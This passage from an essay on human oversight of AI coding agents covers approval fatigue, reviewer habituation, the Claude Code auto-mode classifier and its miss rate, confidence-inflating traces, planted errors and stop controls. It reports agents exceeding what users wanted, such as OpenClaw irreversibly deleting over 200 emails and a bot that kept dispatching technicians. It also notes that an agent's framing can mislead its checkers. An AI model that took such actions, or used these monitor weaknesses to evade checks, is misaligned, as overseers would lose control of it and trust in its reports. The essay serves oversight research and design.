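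Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the *vigilance decrement*, and a weakening response to something repeated *habituation*. People may also decide to check less because of a good record, and that decision can be sound. The argument's third premise is that people check and act less when they believe the risk is lower, and its fourth is that checking weakens further over long sessions. Testing these premises on agents means finding out how much checking declines and why.

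### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines missed more radar signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report the occasional times it moved two steps at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline.

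A watcher may miss more signals because she has become worse at telling them from other events, because she has become more reluctant to report them, or because she looks less often. *Signal detection theory* helps to separate these explanations. Suppose that each step of the billing job gives the developer some amount of doubt. For sound steps, the doubt follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty steps, the curve has the same shape but a higher mean, *d′*, which measures how well she can tell the two apart. She objects whenever her doubt exceeds a criterion, *k*. If she looks at every step, then

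chance of objecting to a faulty step = Φ(*d′* − *k*),

chance of objecting to a sound step = Φ(−*k*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If she looks at only some steps, both chances shrink in proportion.

| The developer's state | *d′* | *k* | Steps she looks at | Faulty steps she objects to | Sound steps she objects to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 69% | 16% |
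| Later, if she discriminates less well | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 50% | 16% |
| Later, if she is more reluctant to object | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 7% |
| Later, if she looks less often | 1.5 | 1.0 | 72% | 50% | 11% |

She catches half of the faulty steps in each of the three later cases. We can tell what has changed only from her objections to sound steps, so researchers can't learn why people miss errors by counting only the errors they miss.

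Researchers have argued for sixty years about whether the vigilance decrement occurs because people become more reluctant to report signals or because they get worse at distinguishing them from non-signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that reluctance often increases, perhaps because people learn how rare signals are, and that the ability to distinguish signals declines mainly in very demanding tasks. Klein and Feltmate warn that a measured decline in this ability may be an artefact when people raise few false alarms or stop looking for a while, though they don't think it always is. Some of what looks like fatigue may therefore be a reasonable adjustment to how rare signals are.

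Experiments in this field also provide the kind of test the third premise needs, because they change people's expectations beforehand. People who first practised with frequent signals did better than people who practised with rare ones, whether signals in the later test were frequent or rare. Expecting fewer signals seems to make people miss more of them. But the signals were simple sights and sounds, and nobody had to understand a program.

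The decrement probably matters less for coding agents than for radar. People miss brief signals, such as a double step, more often than lasting ones, and a faulty function stays in the file until somebody changes it. The decrement also doesn't apply to a developer who is in a meeting while the agent works, because she isn't watching it. It should matter most for someone who watches an agent's screen continuously, as a person might when the agent works in a web browser.

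### When a prompt becomes familiar

People can stop responding to a repeated warning even when they aren't tired. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and fell further with each repetition.

The same thing happens to behaviour over weeks. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked how people responded to permission warnings for three weeks. People heeded the warnings much less over that time, but the decline was far slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. These changes gave no information about danger, so they would have made no difference to people who responded only to the risk. Repetition must therefore have caused at least part of the decline.

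In hospitals, the causes are harder to separate. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, which comes from the amount and complexity of work and the effort of finding the useful alerts. The other is desensitisation to an alert that keeps returning. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described reading an alert once and remembering the next day only that it was "not relevant to me". That could be habituation or a fair conclusion about a useless alert. Some of the clinicians broke the habit after making an error.

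### What a clean record justifies

Suppose the developer expects 10% of the agent's steps to be faulty, and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had seen 2 faulty steps in 20. After *n* checks that find nothing, her estimate should be

2/(20 + *n*).

After 20 clean checks, the user's estimate of the chance of an error reaches 5%, the threshold at which a check is no longer worth her time. If she stops checking at step 21, she does so for that reason, not because she is tired or habituated.

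This assumes that her checks find every error. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study repaired only 39% of silent defects. If her checks find the same share of faults, 20 clean checks should lower her estimate only to about 7%. The record looks the same to her whether her checks find every fault or miss most of them, so she could easily give it too much weight. Once she stops checking, she also stops learning whether the agent has become less reliable, for example because the work has become harder.

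People describe this kind of reasoning, though not always with approval. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant recalled examining an AI's work at first, then deciding to "offload this" once it was doing well. Another said he knew he was skipping checks and called it a problem of discipline. A third said that when she was very busy, she might not even notice.

Figures from Anthropic's own staff fit the idea that people step in less because they have good reason to. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so errors it missed could have inflated the success rate. But if the improvement was real, people had less to correct, and the fall in interventions doesn't necessarily mean weaker oversight.

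### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's experiment comes closest to measuring a decline within a session. Each of its 1,053 paid testers saw one plainly dangerous command among their approval prompts. They were professionals whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

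The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The early figure is arguably more worrying than the decline. Five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had seen many prompts in that session. Even if a tool kept its users as alert as they were at the start, most would still approve the command. These testers may have formed the habit over years of clicking through dialogs, or they may have seen little reason to protect a test environment that held none of their own work.

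Habituation or boredom is a more plausible explanation than learning for the drop in the blocking rate from 17% to 5% after 50 harmless prompts. Suppose a tester gives her initial estimate of how often commands are dangerous as much weight as if it came from *S* earlier prompts. After 50 harmless ones, she should multiply that estimate by *S*/(*S* + 50). For it to fall to 29% of its starting value, as the blocking rate did, *S* would have to be about 21, which is very little experience for a professional tester. The calculation isn't conclusive, because even a small drop in the estimate could lead many people to decide that reading isn't worthwhile.

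Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the researchers chose when to show the command, or how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that refusal rate, nobody can tell whether testers late in a session read the dangerous command and approved it or never read it. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product.

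Users outside the laboratory also approve routinely. They accepted 97% of prompts, though they rejected 39% of plans. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier acceptance rate of 93%, but the difference between the two averages doesn't show that any individual became less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

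General tiredness should make people careless about plans as well as prompts, so the gap between 97% and 39% is evidence against tiredness as the main cause. The gap is consistent with habituation, because plans are rarer and more varied than prompts. People may also be judging risk, since most commands are harmless, while a plan may be safe but still not what the user wants, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to revise it.

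Many users have gone further and removed the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Changing a setting is a deliberate choice rather than a lapse of attention, though users may well do it because the prompts are tedious.

### Reviewers over seven months

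Habits could also change over a longer period than one session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. They compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| Per review | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
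| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Agents' proposed changes did not get smaller either, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did.

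Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, because reviewers who were only revising their trust would approve more while inspecting just as closely. They treat the 22% fall in comments as a sign that inspection declined. But people have less to say about code they approve, and the share of reviews that weren't approvals fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If approvals carry no comments and every other review carries as many as before, that fall alone would reduce the average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, which is nearly the whole decline. Comments may have become rarer because reviewers approved more, with no change in how closely they looked.

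*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, also gives little sign of careless reading. It measured how varied, technical and actionable the comments were, and none of its four measures declined steadily. However, a reviewer who approves a change without reading it leaves no comment to measure. Neither study had data on how many of the approved changes contained defects, or whether the agents' code had improved, so the rise in approvals may have been partly or wholly justified.

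### Programmers who improved between rounds

Checking doesn't always weaken over a session. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the errors in their study, so they could count the ones participants missed. The six tasks came in two rounds of three, and the repair rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second.

| Point reached with a silent defect | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
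|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Repaired it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

The participants checked about as often as before but found more errors. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. One participant had failed a task he thought he had done well, so he suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may also have helped. The improvement suggests that feedback can outweigh any fatigue, as it did in Mackworth's experiments. It doesn't show that developers keep up their checking unaided, because in an ordinary session nobody pauses the work to reveal the silent errors.

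Participants were often highly confident in code that still contained a defect, and the feedback hardly changed this. On tasks with silent defects, their confidence averaged 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. Asking a developer how carefully she has checked may therefore reveal more than asking how sure she is.

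Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but the effect may have worn off after a single correct task. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

A reasoned estimate shouldn't change that fast. If the developer starts with 2 faults in 20, or 10%, a visible failure raises her estimate to 3/21, or 14.3%. A success then lowers it only to 3/22, or 13.6%, so she should check almost as carefully as she did right after the failure. A quicker return to normal would make sense if she believed that errors come in clusters and that the success marked the end of one. Otherwise, it seems to reflect fading alarm more than learning.

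The numbers are too small to rely on. All 11 cases came from six people, who caught one defect when the study's overall rate would predict about four. A few weaker programmers in that group could account for much of the gap, although it remained statistically significant in the researchers' tests. Participants also caught about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after them, so any benefit did not show up in the overall rate.

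Programming skill made a clearer difference. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The share resolved did not rise in this way with experience using AI agents, so frequent use alone doesn't seem to make people good supervisors.

### Watching by indirect signs

Outside the laboratory, developers may watch agents so little that their monitoring has little room to decline. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 mostly experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result.

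When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often relied on an indirect sign, such as an unusually long running time or number of exchanges. One had learned that after half an hour or an hour, an agent might start doing "random things" he hadn't asked for. Running time is easy to monitor, and it can show that an agent is stuck or has lost track of its task. It would not reveal the missing refunds, because the agent writes the faulty function as quickly as a correct one.

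Stepping in partway also seemed inefficient to some developers. One found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so she stopped it, rewrote her instructions and started again. If intervening usually means starting over, it can be reasonable to wait for the result.

After an agent finished, many developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. The interviews describe how people supervised agents in 2025 but don't show whether anyone's checking declined over time.

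### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

The best evidence against a simple decline in checking comes from Anthropic's February 2026 usage report. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, though they should have fallen if people had merely stopped paying attention.

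Anthropic thinks experienced users change how they supervise. In its view, their supervision is better targeted because they focus less on harmless commands and more on how the work is going.

The same figures would appear if people noticed errors later. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent, so interruptions could rise even if she caught fewer errors. Suppose a new user gets ten prompts in a turn and refuses each one 3% of the time, the average rate in Anthropic's later data. She refuses at least one in 26% of turns. If she then turns the prompts off and interrupts in another 4% of turns, she steps in far less often than before, although her interruption rate has nearly doubled. Many of the refusals she no longer makes may have been unnecessary, but some would have stopped an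 error before it did damage.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The comparison also covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, someone had to average about five a day, and people that active may have supervised differently from the start.

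Interruption rates can't decide between the two readings. Researchers would need to know when each error occurred and what happened to it.

| Measurement | If supervision is better aimed | If people notice errors later |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an error to its correction | The same or shorter | Longer |
| Share of errors that nobody corrects | The same or smaller | Larger |
| Work redone after each correction | The same or less | More |

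Studies of why checking weakens would have to follow the same users as they gained experience, on tasks of similar difficulty. Planting errors would be best, because ordinary logs don't record errors that go unnoticed. Randomly assigning some users to approve each action would also separate the effect of that setting from differences between the people who choose it.

### Whether the agent's tone plays a part

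None of these studies varied how the agent wrote. Anthropic's testers judged the text of a command, which contains no confident prose, and their blocking rate was still lower after many prompts. Oversight can evidently weaken even when the agent doesn't sound confident, though confident messages might make it weaken faster. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues complained that an agent's reasoning was wrong about 10% of the time but sounded so confident that "you don't get to know".

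*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether users disagree with an agent less as time passes, and whether the agent's style becomes more confident as they show signs of fatigue. Such records could show that disagreement falls as the agent's confidence rises, but not that the confidence causes the fall, because an agent may also sound more confident late in a session when the job is nearly done.

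An experiment could settle this by giving developers the same long job, with the same errors planted early and late. Each developer would be randomly assigned an agent that reports its progress either confidently or neutrally. If the confident agent's users missed more errors than the others, and the gap stayed constant through the session, that would mean a confident tone reduces checking but doesn't make it decline faster. If the gap grew, that would mean confidence and repetition reinforce each other, as one might suspect from the argument's fourth premise.

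## Interfaces and workflows that keep people able to step in

Urging people to be vigilant does little, so designers have tried changing interfaces and workflows instead. A design can get a person to check at the right moment, help her recognise an error, prompt her to make up her own mind, or give her more time to act. Help with one step doesn't guarantee the next, so a developer might check at the right moment and still fail to notice that the refunds are missing.

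### Asking less often, about larger things

Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that fewer, larger requests get more attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together. In the billing job, the developer would see the totals function, its tests and its database queries side by side. She would be more likely to notice that nothing reads the refunds table than if she had approved a dozen commands one at a time.

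*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing where to require human decisions based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing the requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Reliability is hard to judge, however, because silent errors make an agent's record look better than it is.

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a language model acts as a classifier to guard against dangerous commands between reviews. The agent can read and search files without a check, since this changes nothing. It can also freely edit files inside the project folder, because version control keeps the earlier versions and a person can review the changes later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, send data outside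 or exceed what the user authorised.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that a persuasive explanation can't sway the decision. When its engineers tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far. They think a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The test was of a model rather than a person, but the result fits the suspicion that an agent's account of its work can mislead whoever checks it.

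When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. If the agent has no interface for asking the user, Claude Code ends the run.

In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 250 such actions would have about one needless block, while a user approving actions by hand might face scores of prompts. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

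The production data come from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, on accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

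Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how often the safety system flags each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because they run longer, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. The comparison supports the classifier, but less strongly than the experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

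The classifier would not have caught the missing refunds. The faulty function is an edit inside the project folder, so it never reaches the classifier. The emails do reach it, but the developer asked for them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Fewer prompts may also leave people less familiar with the work. In companies that adopted auto mode, its users proposed about 25% more code changes than others. They may have been more productive anyway, but each of them now has more code to review and has probably seen less of how the agent wrote it. But people who approved prompts by reflex weren't following the work closely either. The production data count harmful actions, so they can't show whether users understand the finished code better or worse.

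### A clearer trace that raised confidence more than accuracy

When a person checks an agent's work, the trace should help her find the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

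In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The participant and agent together reached a wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. People found the trace long and repetitive. One decided, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not on the official website.

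For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries by hand and asked people to judge finished answers.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text linked to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

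Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price. Similarly, writing a totals function, testing it and then building invoices is a reasonable order of work whether or not the totals include refunds.

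The third study tested a redesigned trace built around the list. The new trace marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

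| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the new trace but didn't catch more of them. Their accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, because they rejected fewer right answers. In units of standard deviation (Hedges' *g*), the effect was 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for the time taken to catch an error and 0.85 for confidence when people missed one. With so few participants, all three estimates are very uncertain.

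The change in confidence is the most worrying result. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the redesigned trace, they were about equally sure in both cases. The researchers suspect that the green check marks caused this, since they followed the agent's own account even when it was wrong. In the final study, people less often cited a reasonable process to justify their verdicts, but one participant explained a verdict by saying that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

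The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping, since participants praised it and some used it to find errors. "Assumes no refunds" would have been the most useful line the billing agent could write. But the researchers, not an agent, wrote these lists, and an agent may not be able to identify the assumptions it has made. A check mark would be more trustworthy if it appeared only after an independent test had passed.

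### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People may defer to the AI's verdict even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a decision so that people have to think before they can accept advice. In the best-known form, they commit to a view before they see the AI's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click before they could see the suggestion.

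When the AI was wrong, 8% of people shown ordinary explanations picked the right ingredient, compared with 27% of those who used a forcing design. The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. But people working without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing removed less than half of the harm. Forcing also didn't significantly improve accuracy over all the questions, which suggests that it led people to reject some correct advice too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing first works better than waiting.

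Forcing also takes more effort from users. People found these designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore remove the friction that helped.

Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to supervising an agent. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the plans were flawed, for example because they lacked an essential step. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some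 had to imagine a key step failing, some did both and some did neither.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most. It did better than the what-if question, but did not differ significantly from asking nothing. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people asked about assumptions had lower odds of judging the work accurately than people asked nothing. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add such questions to every plan. It also didn't test having people commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's work, since everyone had already read its plan and draft.

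Before the run, a developer could write down a specific result she expects, such as that a gym member who is charged $50 and refunded $20 should owe $30. This takes a minute, and she can compare the agent's result with her own in seconds. It also forces her to think about refunds before she reads the agent's explanation, which could be clear enough that she overlooks them. It won't help with cases she doesn't think of, so she might ask a colleague who handles the gym's complaints to suggest some.

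### Planting errors to keep people searching

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, and people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener soon learns whether she caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports require anyone whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before screening again.

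An experiment suggests that planted targets help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, whether in one block or spread through the task. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

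Becker and colleagues found that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, which guided people's eyes towards similar shapes. The feedback itself did not account for the improvement. In the decision rule, planted errors raise a person's estimate of *p*, the chance of an error. This corrects a developer who has grown too sure because she never hears about silent errors, but it could make a developer who already had the risk right check more than she should.

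The benefit was largest for targets that resembled the planted ones. If a manager keeps planting missing refunds, developers may become good at finding those but little better at noticing a wrong tax rate. Code is also much harder to search than a screen of letters, so the size of the effect may not be the same.

Planted errors can also measure how well a person checks an agent's work. Suppose a team plants ten errors and the developer finds four of them, along with six real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, she has found about 40% of the real errors. That means there were about 15 (6/0.4), and about nine remain. She would learn that finding no errors in a review is weaker evidence that the work is correct than she thought.

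Planted errors have to be realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from an airport where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged that 34% either looked artificial or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People can learn to spot unrealistic fakes without getting better at the real task. In software, someone must also remove every planted error before the code goes live.

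### Pausing, stopping and undoing

When a person decides to step in, her decision has to take effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and agents, and in 42 of them the people affected had no effective way to repair the damage. By the time Meta's Summer Yue reached her computer, OpenClaw had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. In another case, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

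A stop message in the chat works only if the model processes it in time and complies. A stop control outside the conversation doesn't depend on the model, because it ends the agent's program or withdraws its access to email and files. The user should be able to reach this control wherever she is, for example from her phone during a meeting, and it makes sense to test it before a long run. A sudden stop can leave work half done, so the agent also needs regular checkpoints from which it can safely restart.

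People may hesitate to use a stop that ends everything. Herrmann argues for *intervenability*, which means designing systems so that people can easily intervene temporarily. His example is truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking system because it reacts to cars merging in front of them. Some forget to switch it back on. A better button would suspend the system briefly, turn it back on and signal that it had done so.

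Herrmann ranks interventions by mental effort, from pausing, to taking over or changing a rule, to changing several connected processes at once. He argues that an interface for intervening should be quick to reach, show who is in control, make changes easy to undo and keep a record. These ideas fit coding agents well, which some developers avoid interrupting partway because doing so usually means starting again. But his argument is conceptual. He knows of no complete interface of this kind, so nobody has measured whether one would make people intervene sooner.

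Making actions reversible gives people more time to step in. A coding agent can work on a copy of the database, save a checkpoint after each stage and put emails in a drafts folder. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to return to the step that had gone wrong, change it and continue from there. With a checkpoint at step 6, the developer could do this without losing the earlier work.

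A delay before sending helps in the same way. Suppose the mail program holds the invoices for 30 minutes. If the developer has a 5% chance of noticing the error in any two minutes, she has a 54% chance of catching it before the emails go out. If the chance is 20%, that rises to 96%. The hold does nothing if she never looks, and some actions can't be delayed, while others, such as sending a technician on a wasted journey, can't be undone.

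### Keeping the supervisor capable

All these designs assume a person who still understands the work. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that this understanding fades as people use AI agents, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation." As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice but must still step in when something rare and difficult happens.

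They want developers of agents to treat the supervisor's mental limits as a design requirement, and employers to organise work around those limits. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure a reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the output, and drop productivity targets that punish careful reading. Several of these measures work even when the supervisor's judgement is poor at that moment. For example, scheduled breaks help a tired reviewer who may not realise she needs one.

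Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to follow as they happen. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but don't think these will solve the problem, because a tool can't shorten a shift or give a reviewer back knowledge she has lost.

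Their case is stronger on the risk than on the remedies. Much of their evidence comes from older automation, other uses of AI and people's own reports, and they don't test whether their package of measures helps people stay better at supervising agents. Decline isn't inevitable either, since the Python programmers caught more silent defects in their second round, after feedback. Practice also takes time, about a tenth of a developer's working hours if she codes by hand for half a day each week. That seems worthwhile for someone responsible for a payment system, but less so for someone who uses an agent to tidy spreadsheets.

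### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some of these aims legal duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to intervene or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

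Making people aware of automation bias is probably the least effective of these protections, since teaching people about it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiments. The duties to provide a stop button and a way to reverse output are more concrete, but they don't ensure that anyone will press the button in time.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that writes billing software for a gym would probably not count as high-risk on either date, so its user can't rely on Article 14 for a good stop button.

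### A schedule for a two-hour session

Suppose the billing job grows to two hours, or 60 two-minute steps. The developer can't watch throughout, so she has to decide how often to check. Let *c* be the minutes a check takes, *p* the chance that a step introduces an error, and *r* the minutes of repair added by each further step before she finds the error. Assume for now that every check finds all the errors made so far.

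If she checks every *k* steps, an error waits (*k* − 1)/2 further steps on average. The cost per step of checking and extra repair is then

*c*/*k* + *pr*(*k* − 1)/2.

A larger *k* makes the first term smaller and the second one larger. The total is lowest when

*k* = √(2*c*/(*pr*)).

With a five-minute check, a 10% chance of error and one minute of extra repair per step, *k* is √100, or 10 steps, so she should check every 20 minutes.

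| Checks | Time spent checking | Expected extra repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 300 minutes | 0 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Every 10 steps | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Only at the end | 5 minutes | 177 minutes | 182 minutes |

In practice she should move the checks to suit the work. The first can come a little early, because later steps depend on the totals and failed coding runs often go wrong near the start. The last must come before the agent does anything irreversible. The agent pauses for each check, so the times below count only its working time.

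| When | What the developer does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Reads the plan, writes down what three test members should owe (one with a refund), blocks access to live email and tests the stop | 10 minutes |
| Step 8 (16 minutes) | Runs her three test cases on the totals | 5 minutes |
| Step 18 (36 minutes) | Reviews the invoice code as one batch, with the agent's list of assumptions | 5 minutes |
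| Step 30 (1 hour) | Takes a short break, then tries a case the agent hasn't seen | 5 minutes, plus the break |
| Step 40 (1 hour 20) | Compares the revenue report with last month's accounts | 5 minutes |
| Step 50 (1 hour 40) | Opens a sample of draft invoices, including some with refunds | 5 minutes |
| Step 60 (2 hours) | Checks the recipients and the total billed, then releases the emails with a 30-minute hold | 5 minutes |

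The schedule takes 40 minutes of her time, apart from the break. With it, she would catch the refund error one step after the agent made it, because she decided on the right answer before the run began. If her checks found only half of the errors, each of the others would go unnoticed for about ten more steps, which could add up to an hour of repair. A better test case may therefore help more than an extra check.

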